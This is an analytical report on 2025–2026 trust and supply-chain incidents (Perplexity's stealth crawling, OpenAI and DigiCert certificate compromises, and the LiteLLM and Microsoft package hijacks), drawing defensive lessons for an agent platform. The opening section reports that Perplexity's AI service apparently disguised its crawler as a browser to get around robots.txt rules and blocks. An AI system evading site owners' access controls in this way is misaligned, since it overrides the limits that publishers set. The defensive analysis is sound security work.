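Cloudflare, whose network protects and delivers many websites, keeps a list of "verified bots", automated visitors that identify themselves and follow its rules. In August 2025 it removed Perplexity, a company whose AI answers questions using web pages, from the list.

According to Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025), customers had complained that Perplexity was still getting their content after they blocked its declared crawlers. Cloudflare set up several new websites that no search engine had indexed. It blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers and prohibited all automated visitors in each site's robots.txt, the standard file for telling such visitors what they may read. When Cloudflare's staff asked Perplexity about the sites, the answers still included details of their content.

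Cloudflare attributed this to a second, undeclared program that presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser and kept changing its network addresses. It estimated that this program made 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared one. In the same test, ChatGPT stopped when the robots.txt file disallowed access or when it received a block page. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from the list and added rules to detect and block the undeclared traffic.

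Perplexity rejected the analysis. According to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*, the company said that the 3 to 6 million requests came from BrowserBase, an outside company that runs browsers in the cloud, and that its own use of BrowserBase came to fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also argued that it visited pages to answer users' questions, not to copy the web as a crawler does. Daring Fireball (2025) quotes Perplexity suggesting that Cloudflare might simply have wanted publicity.

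The two companies disagree about who sent the traffic and what the rules should be. If Perplexity's figure is right, it sent at most 1.5% of the undeclared requests, and Cloudflare was badly wrong about the scale. The published accounts don't settle this. But a mistake about the volume wouldn't explain how Perplexity could describe the test sites, and even 45,000 requests a day would be more than enough to read them. Fast Company Middle East notes that Perplexity didn't deny bypassing robots.txt. Perplexity argued that a website that would show a page to a person should also show it to a program acting for that person.

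Signatures would have only partly settled who sent the requests. ChatGPT's agent already signs its requests under a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth, so a website can verify where they came from. But an unsigned request could come from anyone, and sites can't refuse all unsigned requests without turning away human visitors. Removing Perplexity from the list therefore had no direct effect on the undeclared traffic, which Cloudflare had to recognise by its patterns. A federation is in a much better position because its verifiers can reject every request that lacks a valid credential. However, this protects only the connections between deployments, so a revoked member can still visit any public web page a deployment has.

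The dispute over the rules would arise in a federation too. Perplexity argued that the rule for crawlers didn't cover an assistant acting for a user, and a member could make a similar argument about an agent that forwards a customer's request. Cloudflare wrote the policy, ran the tests and made the decision, and it also sells tools for blocking such traffic. Its post mentions no warning to Perplexity and no way to appeal. The operator of an agent platform should expect objections on these grounds if it investigates a member by itself.

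## Signing certificates put at risk at OpenAI and DigiCert

Certificate authorities often revoked abused code-signing certificates late because they didn't know about the abuse. In 2026 OpenAI knew that attackers might have its signing keys, and twice chose to wait about a month before revoking the certificates.

### A malicious package in OpenAI's signing workflow

In late March 2026, attackers took over the account of a lead maintainer of Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests. They published two malicious packages that installed a remote-control program. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*, developers download Axios more than 100 million times a week, and the malicious packages were available for only a few hours.

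OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that on 31 March an automated GitHub Actions workflow downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios. The workflow helped sign OpenAI's macOS apps: ChatGPT, the Atlas browser, and the desktop and command-line versions of Codex, its coding agent. It therefore had access to the signing certificate and to the credentials for notarization, a separate check by Apple.

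OpenAI concluded that the malware probably hadn't copied the certificate, partly because of when the malware ran and when the workflow loaded the certificate. The company treated the certificate as compromised anyway.

OpenAI blamed two settings. The workflow identified one of its components by a floating tag, which someone can move to different code, instead of a fixed hash. It also set no minimum age for new packages. A one-day minimum would have blocked the malicious Axios packages, which disappeared within hours.

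### Why OpenAI waited 28 days

Notarization adds a second check on top of the signature. A developer signs an app with a certificate from Apple and uploads the app to Apple, which scans it for malware and, if it finds none, issues a ticket for that exact app. When a user first opens a downloaded app, macOS looks for both the signature and the ticket. If the ticket is missing, macOS blocks the app by default, but the user can override this.

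OpenAI announced the incident on 10 April. By then it had published new versions of its apps under a new certificate and blocked further notarization under the old one. A thief could still sign a fake ChatGPT with the old certificate but couldn't get it notarized. Apps that Apple had already notarized kept working.

OpenAI scheduled the certificate's full revocation for 8 May, 28 days after the announcement and 38 days after the malware ran. It said that immediate revocation might stop people from downloading its genuine apps or opening them for the first time, and that the delay gave users time to update. It also promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it found any misuse.

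### Who was at risk during the delay

This reasoning is sound for users who obey the warning. The block gives much less protection to users who override it, and an attacker can coach them to do so. A fake download page could claim that the warning is a known fault and show people where to click. Signing the fake app with OpenAI's real certificate would make that claim more believable. The block also has gaps. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Experts claim to have found more weaknesses in Apple's Gatekeeper tool* that macOS's checks don't cover app bundles built on the user's own machine.

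The attackers might also have notarized malware themselves before OpenAI blocked the old certificate, because the same workflow had access to the credentials for both checks. OpenAI reviewed every notarization under the old certificate and found nothing unexpected, which is good evidence that nobody got malware through Apple's check. The review can't rule out that someone signed malware without notarizing it, because that would leave no record with Apple. OpenAI would have to learn of such misuse from its own monitoring or from outsiders, and publishers have often been unaware that attackers were using their certificates.

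Whether to delay revocation depends partly on how likely it is that a thief has the key and how much worse an infection is than an interruption. To take invented numbers, suppose immediate revocation would disable the app for 400,000 people, and waiting 28 days would reduce this to 100,000, sparing 300,000 people an interruption. Suppose also that a thief with the key could use the delay to infect 1,000 people who override the warning. If there is a 5% chance that a thief has the key, waiting causes 50 infections on average, so it is the better choice unless one infection is worse than 6,000 interruptions. If the chance is 50%, waiting causes 500 infections on average, and that threshold drops to 600 interruptions.

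OpenAI didn't publish how many users had updated or how many override such warnings, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real numbers. OpenAI thought the theft had probably failed, so the delay in April seems reasonable. But an operator that can see which versions its members run could do better than a fixed date by revoking the old key as soon as, say, 95% of deployments have upgraded.

### What users saw after the first revocation

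The first revocation seems to have happened on time. On 10 May a user wrote on Apple's support forum that macOS had flagged Atlas as malware and deleted it two days earlier (Matiello11, 2026, *macos deleted my chatgpt Atlas*). heise online's *Alleged malware* reports that journalists reproduced the warning with an old copy of Atlas, while current versions of OpenAI's apps ran normally.

OpenAI's explanation for the delay mentioned new downloads and first-time launches, but after the revocation macOS also trashed apps that people had used for months. Some users got the warning right after restarting, without opening the app. This strengthens the case for waiting, because immediate revocation would have done the same to everyone with an old version.

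The warning was also misleading because, as Hardwareluxx's *OpenAI-Apps auf dem Mac* notes, it doesn't clearly distinguish malware from a revoked signature. The forum user went back to OpenAI's website for a new copy, but macOS blocked that installer too, perhaps because the site still offered an old one or his browser had kept one. Two people who replied told him to look for an "Open Anyway" button if he was sure of the source. Users may therefore learn from misleading warnings to override the check that OpenAI was relying on.

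When an agent platform's verifier refuses to start the software, it should show the actual reason, such as "the operator has replaced this signing key; install version 4.3", and keep the deployment's data and settings. Before revoking a key, the operator needs to check every installer on its website and any mirrors.

### The second replacement in May

On 11 May, three days after the first revocation date, attackers compromised the TanStack libraries, and the malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attackers got into some of the source code repositories those employees could access and copied a limited amount of "credential material". The repositories contained signing certificates, and OpenAI listed its signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android as affected.

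| | Axios incident | TanStack incident |
|---|---|---|
| Route to the keys | Signing workflow | Two employees' devices |
| Signing keys at risk | macOS | macOS, iOS, Windows and Android |
| OpenAI's evidence of theft | Certificate probably not copied | Some credentials copied from the repositories |
| Announcement | 10 April | 13 May |
| Planned macOS revocation | 8 May (28 days later) | 12 June (30 days later) |
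| Did it happen on time? | Apparently yes | Unclear |

The certificate that OpenAI introduced in April was almost certainly among those it replaced in May. OpenAI never said so directly, but ChatGPT 1.2026.051 was the first version signed with the April certificate, and in May OpenAI gave the later 1.2026.118 as the last version signed with the certificate it was retiring. (AppleInsider's *Another OpenAI hack puts ChatGPT Mac users on an update deadline* gives 1.2026.125, which leads to the same conclusion.) The version numbers for Codex and Atlas follow the same pattern. The April certificate therefore lasted about a month before OpenAI had to treat it as exposed too.

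OpenAI was fixing the weaknesses from March in stages, and the two devices didn't yet have the settings that would have blocked the download. The new controls included a minimum package age and checks on where packages came from. The age limit was probably the more useful control here, because the malicious TanStack packages carried accurate provenance. Replacing a key gives little protection if the next attacker can get to the new one. A signing key kept in dedicated hardware would not have been in a repository that malware on an employee's laptop could read.

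OpenAI gave nearly the same reasons for waiting in May as in April, although the evidence of theft was stronger. It reported no misuse but didn't say whether the signing keys were among the copied credentials. If they were, the chance that a thief had a working key was much higher than in April, so an equally long delay needed a better justification. A shorter deadline might also have been practical, because anyone still using the apps after 8 May had recently updated them.

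The argument about notarization also applies only to macOS, because Windows has no equivalent step that OpenAI could ask Microsoft to block. OpenAI told Windows users they didn't need to do anything, and gave no date for revoking the Windows certificate.

### How attackers obtained certificates from DigiCert

OpenAI's problem was the possible theft of its own keys. At DigiCert, a large certificate authority, attackers obtained new certificates in the names of its customers without taking a key from any of them. DigiCert's incident report, which NewMaxx (2026), in *DigiCert Misissuance via Support-Channel Compromise (Mozilla Bug 2033170)*, summarises, gives most of this timeline:

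1. On 2 April 2026, an attacker posing as a customer contacted the support team by chat and sent a ZIP file that supposedly held a screenshot. The file contained a program. Security software blocked four attempts, but the fifth infected a support analyst's computer.
2. On 3 April, DigiCert found the infection, removed the machine from its network and concluded that the incident was over.
3. A second analyst's computer had no working security sensor. The same trick infected it on 4 April, according to VPNCentral's *DigiCert breach exposed EV code signing certificates*.
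4. From 5 April, outsiders reported malware with valid DigiCert certificates. Staff first handled these reports as ordinary abuse by customers.
5. On 14 April, DigiCert widened its investigation and discovered the second computer.
6. On 17 April, it revoked the last of the certificates it had identified.

The certificates were "extended validation" certificates, for which the authority checks the applicant's legal identity more thoroughly. Those checks had worked, and the customers were genuine. But the support portal let analysts see an account as the customer saw it, including the initialization codes for certificates that had been ordered but not yet collected. Analysts couldn't place or change orders, but anyone with the code for an approved order could collect the certificate, so the attacker only had to read the codes.

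DigiCert revoked 60 certificates and tied 27 of them to the attacker, 11 through outside reports and 16 through its own investigation. It revoked the other 33 as a precaution because the attacker might have seen their codes. The Hacker News' *GoldenEyeDog Subgroup Linked to DigiCert Breach and Code-Signing Certificate Theft* (2026) reports that Expel, a security company, blamed a Chinese cybercrime group that signed its own malware with the certificates.

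The second infection lasted ten days by these dates, although Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* puts it at almost two weeks. DigiCert's first investigation did not check whether the security sensor was working on the computers of all staff who might have received the file, so a computer that raised no alarm looked clean. DigiCert said it was lucky that an outside researcher had pressed it about the abused certificates.

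DigiCert revoked each certificate within 24 hours of identifying it, but the last revocation came 12 days after the first outside reports. An operator that reports how quickly it revokes should count from the first complaint, because counting from identification makes the response sound faster than it was. DigiCert did well to backdate each revocation to the day of issue, which was the safe option. That was an easy decision for the 27 certificates that only the attacker had used, but backdating the revocation of the other 33 may have invalidated some customers' genuine software.

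An agent platform could have the same weakness if its support staff can see the codes that new deployments use to enrol. A thief could read a code and enrol a deployment in a member's name. To prevent this, the operator can ask for the deployment's public key when the organisation applies, and make the code valid only for that key.

### Microsoft Defender deletes two root certificates

On 30 April Microsoft released an update that made Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, identify two of DigiCert's root certificates as a trojan. Trust in every certificate issued under a root depends on that root. On some computers Defender deleted the two roots from the list of authorities that Windows trusts, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*.

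This error came less than two weeks after DigiCert's last revocation, but Hanspal (2026), in *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*, describes the two events as separate. Microsoft confirmed that its detection rule was wrong and released a corrected update, which should also have restored the deleted certificates.

Deleting a root certificate affects far more than the 60 customer certificates that DigiCert revoked, because a computer without the root may reject every website and program that depends on it. DigiCert couldn't prevent or repair this because the faulty rule was Microsoft's. An agent platform should therefore keep its trust anchors where other security software is unlikely to change them, and raise an alarm if one disappears.

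### What a second gate does for an operator

Apple's check gave OpenAI time to move users to new versions, because a thief with the old certificate could no longer produce an app that macOS would open without a warning. An operator could get similar protection by having an independent certifier countersign every release. If the operator suspected that someone had stolen its key, the certifier would stop countersigning anything signed with that key. The 60 deployments that use version 4.3 would keep running it while the operator signed a new copy with a new key.

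This would work better in a federation than on a Mac if the verifiers didn't let anyone override a missing countersignature. An operator that publishes a list of its genuine releases hardly needs to wait before revoking the old key, because the listed releases stay valid afterwards. OpenAI couldn't do this on macOS, where revocation affected genuine and fake apps alike.

As with threshold signing, a second gate adds much less if one theft can defeat both. At OpenAI, a single workflow had access to the credentials for both gates. Apple's gate was still useful because Apple scans each app, keeps its own records and can refuse new requests. The certifier for an agent platform needs the same powers, and the operator's build system should not be able to request a countersignature by itself.

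A second gate can also block good software by mistake. If each gate independently has a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting a release, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98² = 3.96%. As the Defender error shows, a protective tool can cause such a failure without being attacked. The operator and the certifier should agree in advance on how to overrule a mistaken refusal, perhaps with signatures from several member organisations.

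Apple's checks also can't protect anyone from Apple, because Apple both issues the developers' certificates and runs notarization. For the same reason, a federation's certifier should be independent of its operator.

### What an outside certificate authority adds to the risk

Attackers signed malware in the names of DigiCert customers who had done nothing wrong. An operator that relies on an outside certificate authority takes on risks from that authority's support desk, staff computers and identity checks, and the operator's own security doesn't reduce them.

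The identity checks have failed as well. TechRadar's *Microsoft takes down 'Fox Tempest' cybercrime service* describes a group that allegedly used stolen identities to get more than 1,000 certificates from Microsoft's own signing service. Each was valid for only 72 hours, but that is little protection against someone who can keep obtaining new ones. The group's customers used the certificates to sign malware that Windows at first accepted as legitimate.

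Identity checks also leave the authority with sensitive documents. In November 2026, *Certificate authority DigiCert reports data breach involving business customer info* (Greig, 2026) reported a second breach, in which someone accessed customers' contact details and documents such as passports and utility bills. DigiCert knew of no misuse, but such documents could help an impostor apply for a certificate elsewhere.

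The worst failure of the year was at eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority. In April 2025 its staff used a script they had written to move newly generated keys between two brands of security hardware. According to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*, one faulty line reduced some private keys to numbers below 256, so anyone could find them by trying every possibility. The certificates were public for about 18 months and passed two rounds of audits before an outsider reported the flaw on 17 October 2026.

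The flaw affected eight of eMudhra's intermediate certificate authorities. Biometric Update's *eMudhra cryptographic failure raises questions about digital identity trust* reports that two of these issued code-signing certificates and were trusted by Microsoft. With either authority's key, an attacker could have issued a certificate in the name of almost any software publisher, even one that wasn't an eMudhra customer. Using a better authority would therefore not have protected an operator whose verifiers accepted any publisher certificate that Windows trusts.

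Some software also took longer than the rest to block the six authorities for websites. Apple began blocking them on 19 October in its browser and in apps that use its security frameworks, according to Apple's *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs*. But the block did not apply to command-line tools such as curl, which used a separate file of trusted roots. Apple corrected that file in its newer systems on 9 November and in older ones on 20 November, according to *Compromised eMudhra certificates, an update* (hoakley, 2026). On an older system, an agent that downloaded its tools with curl could have remained exposed for a month after the browser began blocking the authorities.

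The response also affected customers with sound certificates. Microsoft announced that it would remove all ten of eMudhra's remaining roots starting 16 November, and eMudhra estimated that about 30,000 certificates might have to move to other chains. Removing a root that a federation's verifiers depend on could make them reject every release from the operator, including the update meant to replace the root.

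An operator can avoid most of this by shipping its own root keys with the platform, as TUF does, and accepting releases only under those keys. It would then have to protect the keys itself and would still need Apple's approval for any Mac app. Outside authorities are more useful for checking who a new member is. Even then, the operator can record the member's public key at enrolment and refuse a different key until someone at the organisation confirms the change. A wrongly issued certificate then isn't enough to impersonate an existing member.

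## Malicious releases published under the real publisher's name

Attackers who sign malware with someone else's certificate still have to persuade people to download it, but those who take over a publisher's release process can have the publisher deliver it for them. The best-known case is SolarWinds, a US company whose Orion software monitors corporate networks. In 2020 attackers put a program on its build system that waited for an Orion build to start, swapped one source file for their own and restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds signed the result and offered it as an ordinary update, which as many as 18,000 customers downloaded. The malware lay dormant for up to two weeks after installation. The security company FireEye discovered it in December 2020, about nine months after the first infected updates, by tracing a break-in on its own network back to Orion.

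### Two LiteLLM packages that bypassed the build pipeline

LiteLLM had two incidents of this kind in 2026. The company publishes a library for calling language models and a gateway that organisations run on their own servers. The gateway sits between their agents and the AI services and holds the keys to those services. LiteLLM is therefore one of the closest real counterparts to the operator in the invented federation, although it doesn't control which installations may connect to one another.

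On 24 March, attackers uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 of LiteLLM to PyPI. Both contained a program that sent passwords and keys to an outside server. PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Customers who ran the official container image (the gateway bundled with everything it needs to run) were safe, because that image specified exact versions of its components.

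Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, blame three weaknesses in LiteLLM's release process. LiteLLM ran its tests, security scans and publishing steps in one shared environment. It kept long-lived publishing passwords there, where any step could read them. The environment also downloaded whichever version of Trivy, a security scanner, was current. When attackers compromised Trivy, LiteLLM's security scan ran the malicious copy, which could read the passwords.

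The attackers then uploaded their packages straight to PyPI without using LiteLLM's build pipeline. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) notes that the official source repository had no matching release, so comparing PyPI with the repository would have exposed the packages. A researcher discovered the attack largely by luck, after investigating a crash that one of the packages caused inside a code editor.

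In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the forty-minute attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

### What LiteLLM changed after March

LiteLLM stopped publishing for six days and released version 1.83.0 on 30 March through a new pipeline. Its plan had four main parts:

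- **Isolated builds.** Unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing each run in a separate environment, so a compromised scanner can't read the publishing credentials.
- **Trusted publishing.** PyPI gives a short-lived upload token to one named workflow, which replaces the stored password.
- **Signed images.** LiteLLM signs its container images with cosign, Sigstore's tool for this purpose, using a stored key.
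- **Fixed versions and a waiting period.** The pipeline uses exact versions of its components and waits before adopting new ones.

IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists further controls in place by October, including a private repository for releases and a single publishing account tied to one laptop in the office. LiteLLM also hired outside auditors and offered rewards for reports of supply-chain weaknesses.

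These measures were sensible and would probably have stopped a repeat of March. But Dholakia and Jaff wanted signatures to protect users from stolen registry credentials, altered files in a registry and version labels moved to different files. In each case, LiteLLM has built a good release and someone interferes afterwards. A signature gives no protection if the attacker makes LiteLLM's own pipeline build a bad release.

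### A master key that LiteLLM marked for revocation

Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the second incident to 27 May, when LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to one of its own deployments of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool whose agents write code changes and submit them to GitHub. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the file's history and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but they never revoked the master key.

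An attacker used the key on 10 October, 136 days after it leaked. If the key had expired after 30 days, it would have been useless from 26 June, regardless of what the staff forgot. LiteLLM could also have kept the task open until someone had tested the old key and confirmed that the deployment rejected it. Harmless test requests would confirm a revocation in a federation in much the same way.

The master key shouldn't have led to the release process, but it did because the agents needed a GitHub token to submit their changes, and LiteLLM had given them one that belonged to an owner of its GitHub organisation. That token gave the attacker control of every repository the company had. GitHub issues such tokens after the owner has passed two-factor authentication and doesn't require the second factor again before sensitive changes. The attacker used this access to collect tokens belonging to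 two engineers with maintainer rights and credentials for several other internal systems.

Anyone who runs coding agents could make the same mistake. An agent that only proposes changes needs its own account, with permission to do nothing else. With that restriction in place, the attacker would have had to get a malicious proposal past LiteLLM's reviewers.

Most of this account comes from LiteLLM, whose first version was wrong. On 21 October the company suspected that the attacker had entered through a recently patched flaw and taken the tokens from log files, but it replaced that explanation two days later. The later version is more convincing because it identifies the public commit that contained the key, although the attacker had deleted some of the records investigators would normally use. Ankura (2026), a consultancy, reports no established link to the March attack.

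### From publication to removal on 21 October

The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives most of the times below. The others come from Jensen and Wang and from IT-Administrator.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides protections on the release repository and makes the pipeline take its source from a lookalike repository |
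| 11:39 | The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | It publishes the container images |
| 11:53 | The attacker starts deleting the records of the pipeline's runs |
| 12:06 | A researcher at Upwind, a security company, reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's staff learn of the release |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| About 13:51 | The affected labels are gone from GitHub's container registry |
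| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes the clean-up on Docker Hub, the other container registry |

The package was available for 1 hour 44 minutes, and the images on Docker Hub for 2 hours 34 minutes. Most of the package's time online passed before the staff knew about the problem. Once they knew, they got the package quarantined in less than half an hour, but it was not yet 6 a.m. in California, and almost an hour had passed since the researcher's report. The images took longer because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to Docker Hub. An operator with members in several time zones could give some of them the right to suspend a release.

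LiteLLM also missed an earlier chance to stop the release. The attacker had finished changing the release repository at least 31 minutes before the package appeared. If disabling a protection had automatically blocked releases for a few hours, the staff might have woken up to an alarm before anything was published.

The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious package, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). The number of affected organisations is unknown, because one automated build system can download a package many times. LiteLLM normally gets about 23 million downloads a week, according to Help Net Security, which is about 237,000 in 1 hour 44 minutes if spread evenly (23 million × 104 / 10,080). So, very roughly, a fifth of the downloads in that period were of the malicious version. Most of the rest probably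 came from systems set to install a particular older version.

Removing the package from PyPI didn't protect people who had already installed it. The malware ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM, and installing a clean version didn't recover the stolen credentials. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

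After a release like this, the operator of the invented federation would have to revoke the version so that no more deployments install it. It would also have to revoke the admission credential of every deployment that had run the version, because the malware could have copied the deployment's key. Those deployments could return with new keys on rebuilt machines. If the operator revoked only the version, the attacker could connect to other deployments under the name of an honest member that had already upgraded.

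### Why two-person approval failed

LiteLLM normally required an authorised engineer to start each release and a special account, locked to a physical device in the office, to approve it. A remote attacker with two stolen tokens couldn't have given that approval. But LiteLLM had relaxed the rule earlier that week so that it could ship fixes more often, and any engineer could now start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. This satisfied GitHub's check for two separate accounts, which could not detect that one person was using both.

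Keeping the device might not have been enough. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax or remove the requirement. They think the attacker used separate accounts to attract less attention.

The release repository also required approval for changes, and this restriction held at first. The attacker tried to get the change approved in the normal way and failed, then used the owner's stolen token to turn the requirement off. Requiring three or four approvals would have made little difference, because that one theft let the attacker disable the rule itself. The threshold calculation for stolen keys has the same weakness when several holders keep their keys in one account.

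The approvals therefore need to be checked somewhere the owner of the source repository doesn't control. In the invented federation, key holders sign each release on their own machines and 200 verifiers check the signatures, so an attacker with full control of the operator's GitHub account can't switch off that check. The key holders also have to check where each package came from, or they would have signed LiteLLM's malicious release too.

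Urgent fixes will sometimes justify an exception to the release rules. The exception should require the same signatures as a change of keys and expire on a stated date.

### Which checks version 1.107.0 would have passed

In this table, a release passes a check if the check would have let it through.

| Check | Result for version 1.107.0 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Passed | LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the release |
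| Two approvals | Passed | The attacker held two engineers' tokens |
| Log entry | Would have passed | The pipeline could have logged this release like any other |
| Source repository in provenance | Depended on the verifier | Only a comparison with the exact expected name would have rejected it |
| Reproducible build | Depended on the verifier | The result depends on which source the rebuilders use |
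| One-day waiting period | Would have failed | LiteLLM and PyPI removed the release within three hours |

Help Net Security reports that the container image's build records listed Berri-AI/litellm as the source, whereas the genuine repository is BerriAI/litellm. An automated comparison of the two names would catch the extra hyphen, which a person could easily overlook. It is unclear what provenance, if any, the PyPI packages carried.

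A verifier would also have had to check the source named in the record. The attacker ran LiteLLM's genuine release workflow on the wrong source, so a rule that checked only the workflow's identity would probably have accepted the image. An operator should therefore publish the expected names of both the workflow and the source in its TUF metadata, and its verifiers should reject a release if either name differs.

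A careful verifier would have caught this release, but only because the attacker used a separate repository, so the provenance named the wrong source. With the owner's token, the attacker could probably have put the malicious code in the genuine repository, and the provenance would then have named the right source. The attacker may have avoided this because the code would have been in public view.

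IT-Administrator reports that the official source for version 1.107.0 didn't contain the malware. Rebuilding the package from that source would have produced a different digest, which could have exposed the switch. But rebuilders who followed the build record to the lookalike repository might have reproduced the malicious package exactly and confirmed it as genuine. Rebuilders therefore need to get the source's location from the operator's signed metadata, as the verifiers do.

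After the March incident, LiteLLM had done a simpler check, comparing every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with its source code and finding no differences. Such a comparison is fairly easy when a package consists mostly of readable Python files. Version 1.107.0 came in seven builds for macOS, Linux and Windows, and comparing them would have taken more work if they contained compiled code. The comparison would still have shown the extra startup files that carried the malware.

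An entry in an independent public log would mainly have helped the investigation, because the attacker deleted the pipeline's records within 15 minutes but nobody could have deleted the entry. It would hardly have raised suspicion, since LiteLLM releases new versions frequently and the official repository already had source code labelled 1.107.0.

The waiting period is the only check in the table that would have stopped the release without any knowledge of LiteLLM's repositories. It would also have stopped the March packages. It works because someone else examines new packages quickly. In October, a researcher reported the attack after 27 minutes. It would not have stopped the SolarWinds malware, which went undetected for months. For urgent fixes, the operator of an agent platform might allow immediate installation if extra key holders outside its staff have signed the release.

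### Accurate provenance on the malicious TanStack packages

The malicious TanStack packages of May 2026 carried valid and accurate provenance. They reached two OpenAI employees' devices and were part of a wave of attacks called Mini Shai-Hulud. According to LiteLLM, the wave affected more than 170 packages on npm, the main JavaScript package repository, and two on PyPI.

The attackers had exploited the cache that TanStack's builds shared, so TanStack's real release process built the malicious packages. A verifier that compared the source repository with the expected name would have accepted them, because their record was accurate and contained nothing suspicious. The same verifier would have rejected LiteLLM's container image in October because the image's record, though also accurate, contained something suspicious.

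A verifier that required SLSA's level L3, and trusted TanStack's build set-up only to L2, would have rejected the malicious TanStack packages. It would also have rejected every genuine TanStack release built the same way, which is probably why few users would have chosen to require L3 before the attack. The operator of an agent platform controls its own builds and can meet L3 before its verifiers start to require it.

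An independent rebuild would probably have caught the attack too, since the rebuilders' machines wouldn't have used the poisoned cache.

### New keys and keyless signing

LiteLLM assumed the attacker might have copied every credential it had. It removed all but one account from its GitHub organisation and began revoking every token for its internal systems and suppliers. On 23 October, it replaced the key that signed its container images.

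The replacement caused a problem for users who had followed LiteLLM's advice to download the public key from one fixed point in its source history, so that nobody could substitute another key later. They now had to switch to a new key, and at first they had to get it from a GitHub organisation that an attacker had recently controlled. On 30 October LiteLLM added the new key's fingerprint, a short digest that users can check their copy of the key against, to its incident report. It also announced that GitHub now marked the change as verified. Fedora had a similar problem when it replaced its key in 2008.

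With TUF, the holders of the offline root keys would have signed the replacement key, and every verifier would have switched to it automatically. The malicious image and the genuine older ones also had signatures from the same old key, so users who wanted to keep an older version, such as 1.106.2, needed its digest to be certain they had the right file.

LiteLLM announced on 15 November that it had moved to keyless signing, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3. Users no longer have a stored key to replace after a theft, but the security of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation is now more important. Keyless signing wouldn't have stopped the October attack, because the attacker ran the real workflow and Sigstore would have issued it a certificate.

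### Slower releases and private fixes

LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule because of pressure to ship fixes quickly. On 2 November it announced changes to its release schedule and a trial of a version with long-term support. If more customers can stay on one supported version, LiteLLM may need fewer hurried releases. Later that month it reported that the security company Trail of Bits had helped to harden its software, with fixes still to come.

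LiteLLM has also committed to releasing the most serious security fixes first through a private registry, which opened on 12 November, and publishing them for everyone later. *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* (Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) justifies this by arguing that attackers can use AI agents to turn a public fix into a working attack before users have upgraded. Customers on the company's private enterprise release had also escaped the October attack.

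A private registry gives its users time to upgrade, but everyone else stays vulnerable for longer, and a customer with early access could leak the fix or exploit the flaw. In a federation, all 60 organisations would need access at the same time, because one vulnerable deployment can endanger its peers, and it would be hard to keep the flaw secret among so many.

Private releases also complicate monitoring, because someone watching a public log can't tell a secret security fix for a few members from a secret release ordered by a government. The operator could log the fix's digest immediately and publish the source code within a fixed period, perhaps two weeks. Members could then treat any entry still without published source after that period as a reason to stop upgrading.

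### The Microsoft Agent Framework releases

On 17 November 2026, less than four weeks after LiteLLM's second incident, attackers published malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, an open-source framework for building and coordinating AI agents. Versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 appeared on PyPI 33 minutes apart, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026). PyPI had quarantined both by the next day, when the report was published. As with LiteLLM, the malware ran whenever Python started, and it collected credentials.

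When the attack was reported, no outsider had established how the attackers got the right to publish. The answer determines which checks would have worked. If they stole an upload credential and bypassed Microsoft's build process, as in LiteLLM's March incident, a verifier that required provenance from that process would have rejected the packages. If they took over the build process, as in October, the packages could have carried a valid signature and valid provenance. A one-day waiting period would probably have protected users in either case.

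The Microsoft incident also shows that a victim may have to revoke more than stored passwords. SafeDep, a security company that examined the packages, found that the malware requested new access tokens from the victim's cloud platform. Replacing the stored passwords and keys doesn't cancel those tokens. An organisation that ran an affected version in an agent deployment therefore has to identify which identities the machine could use and withdraw any access the cloud platform granted them after the malware arrived.
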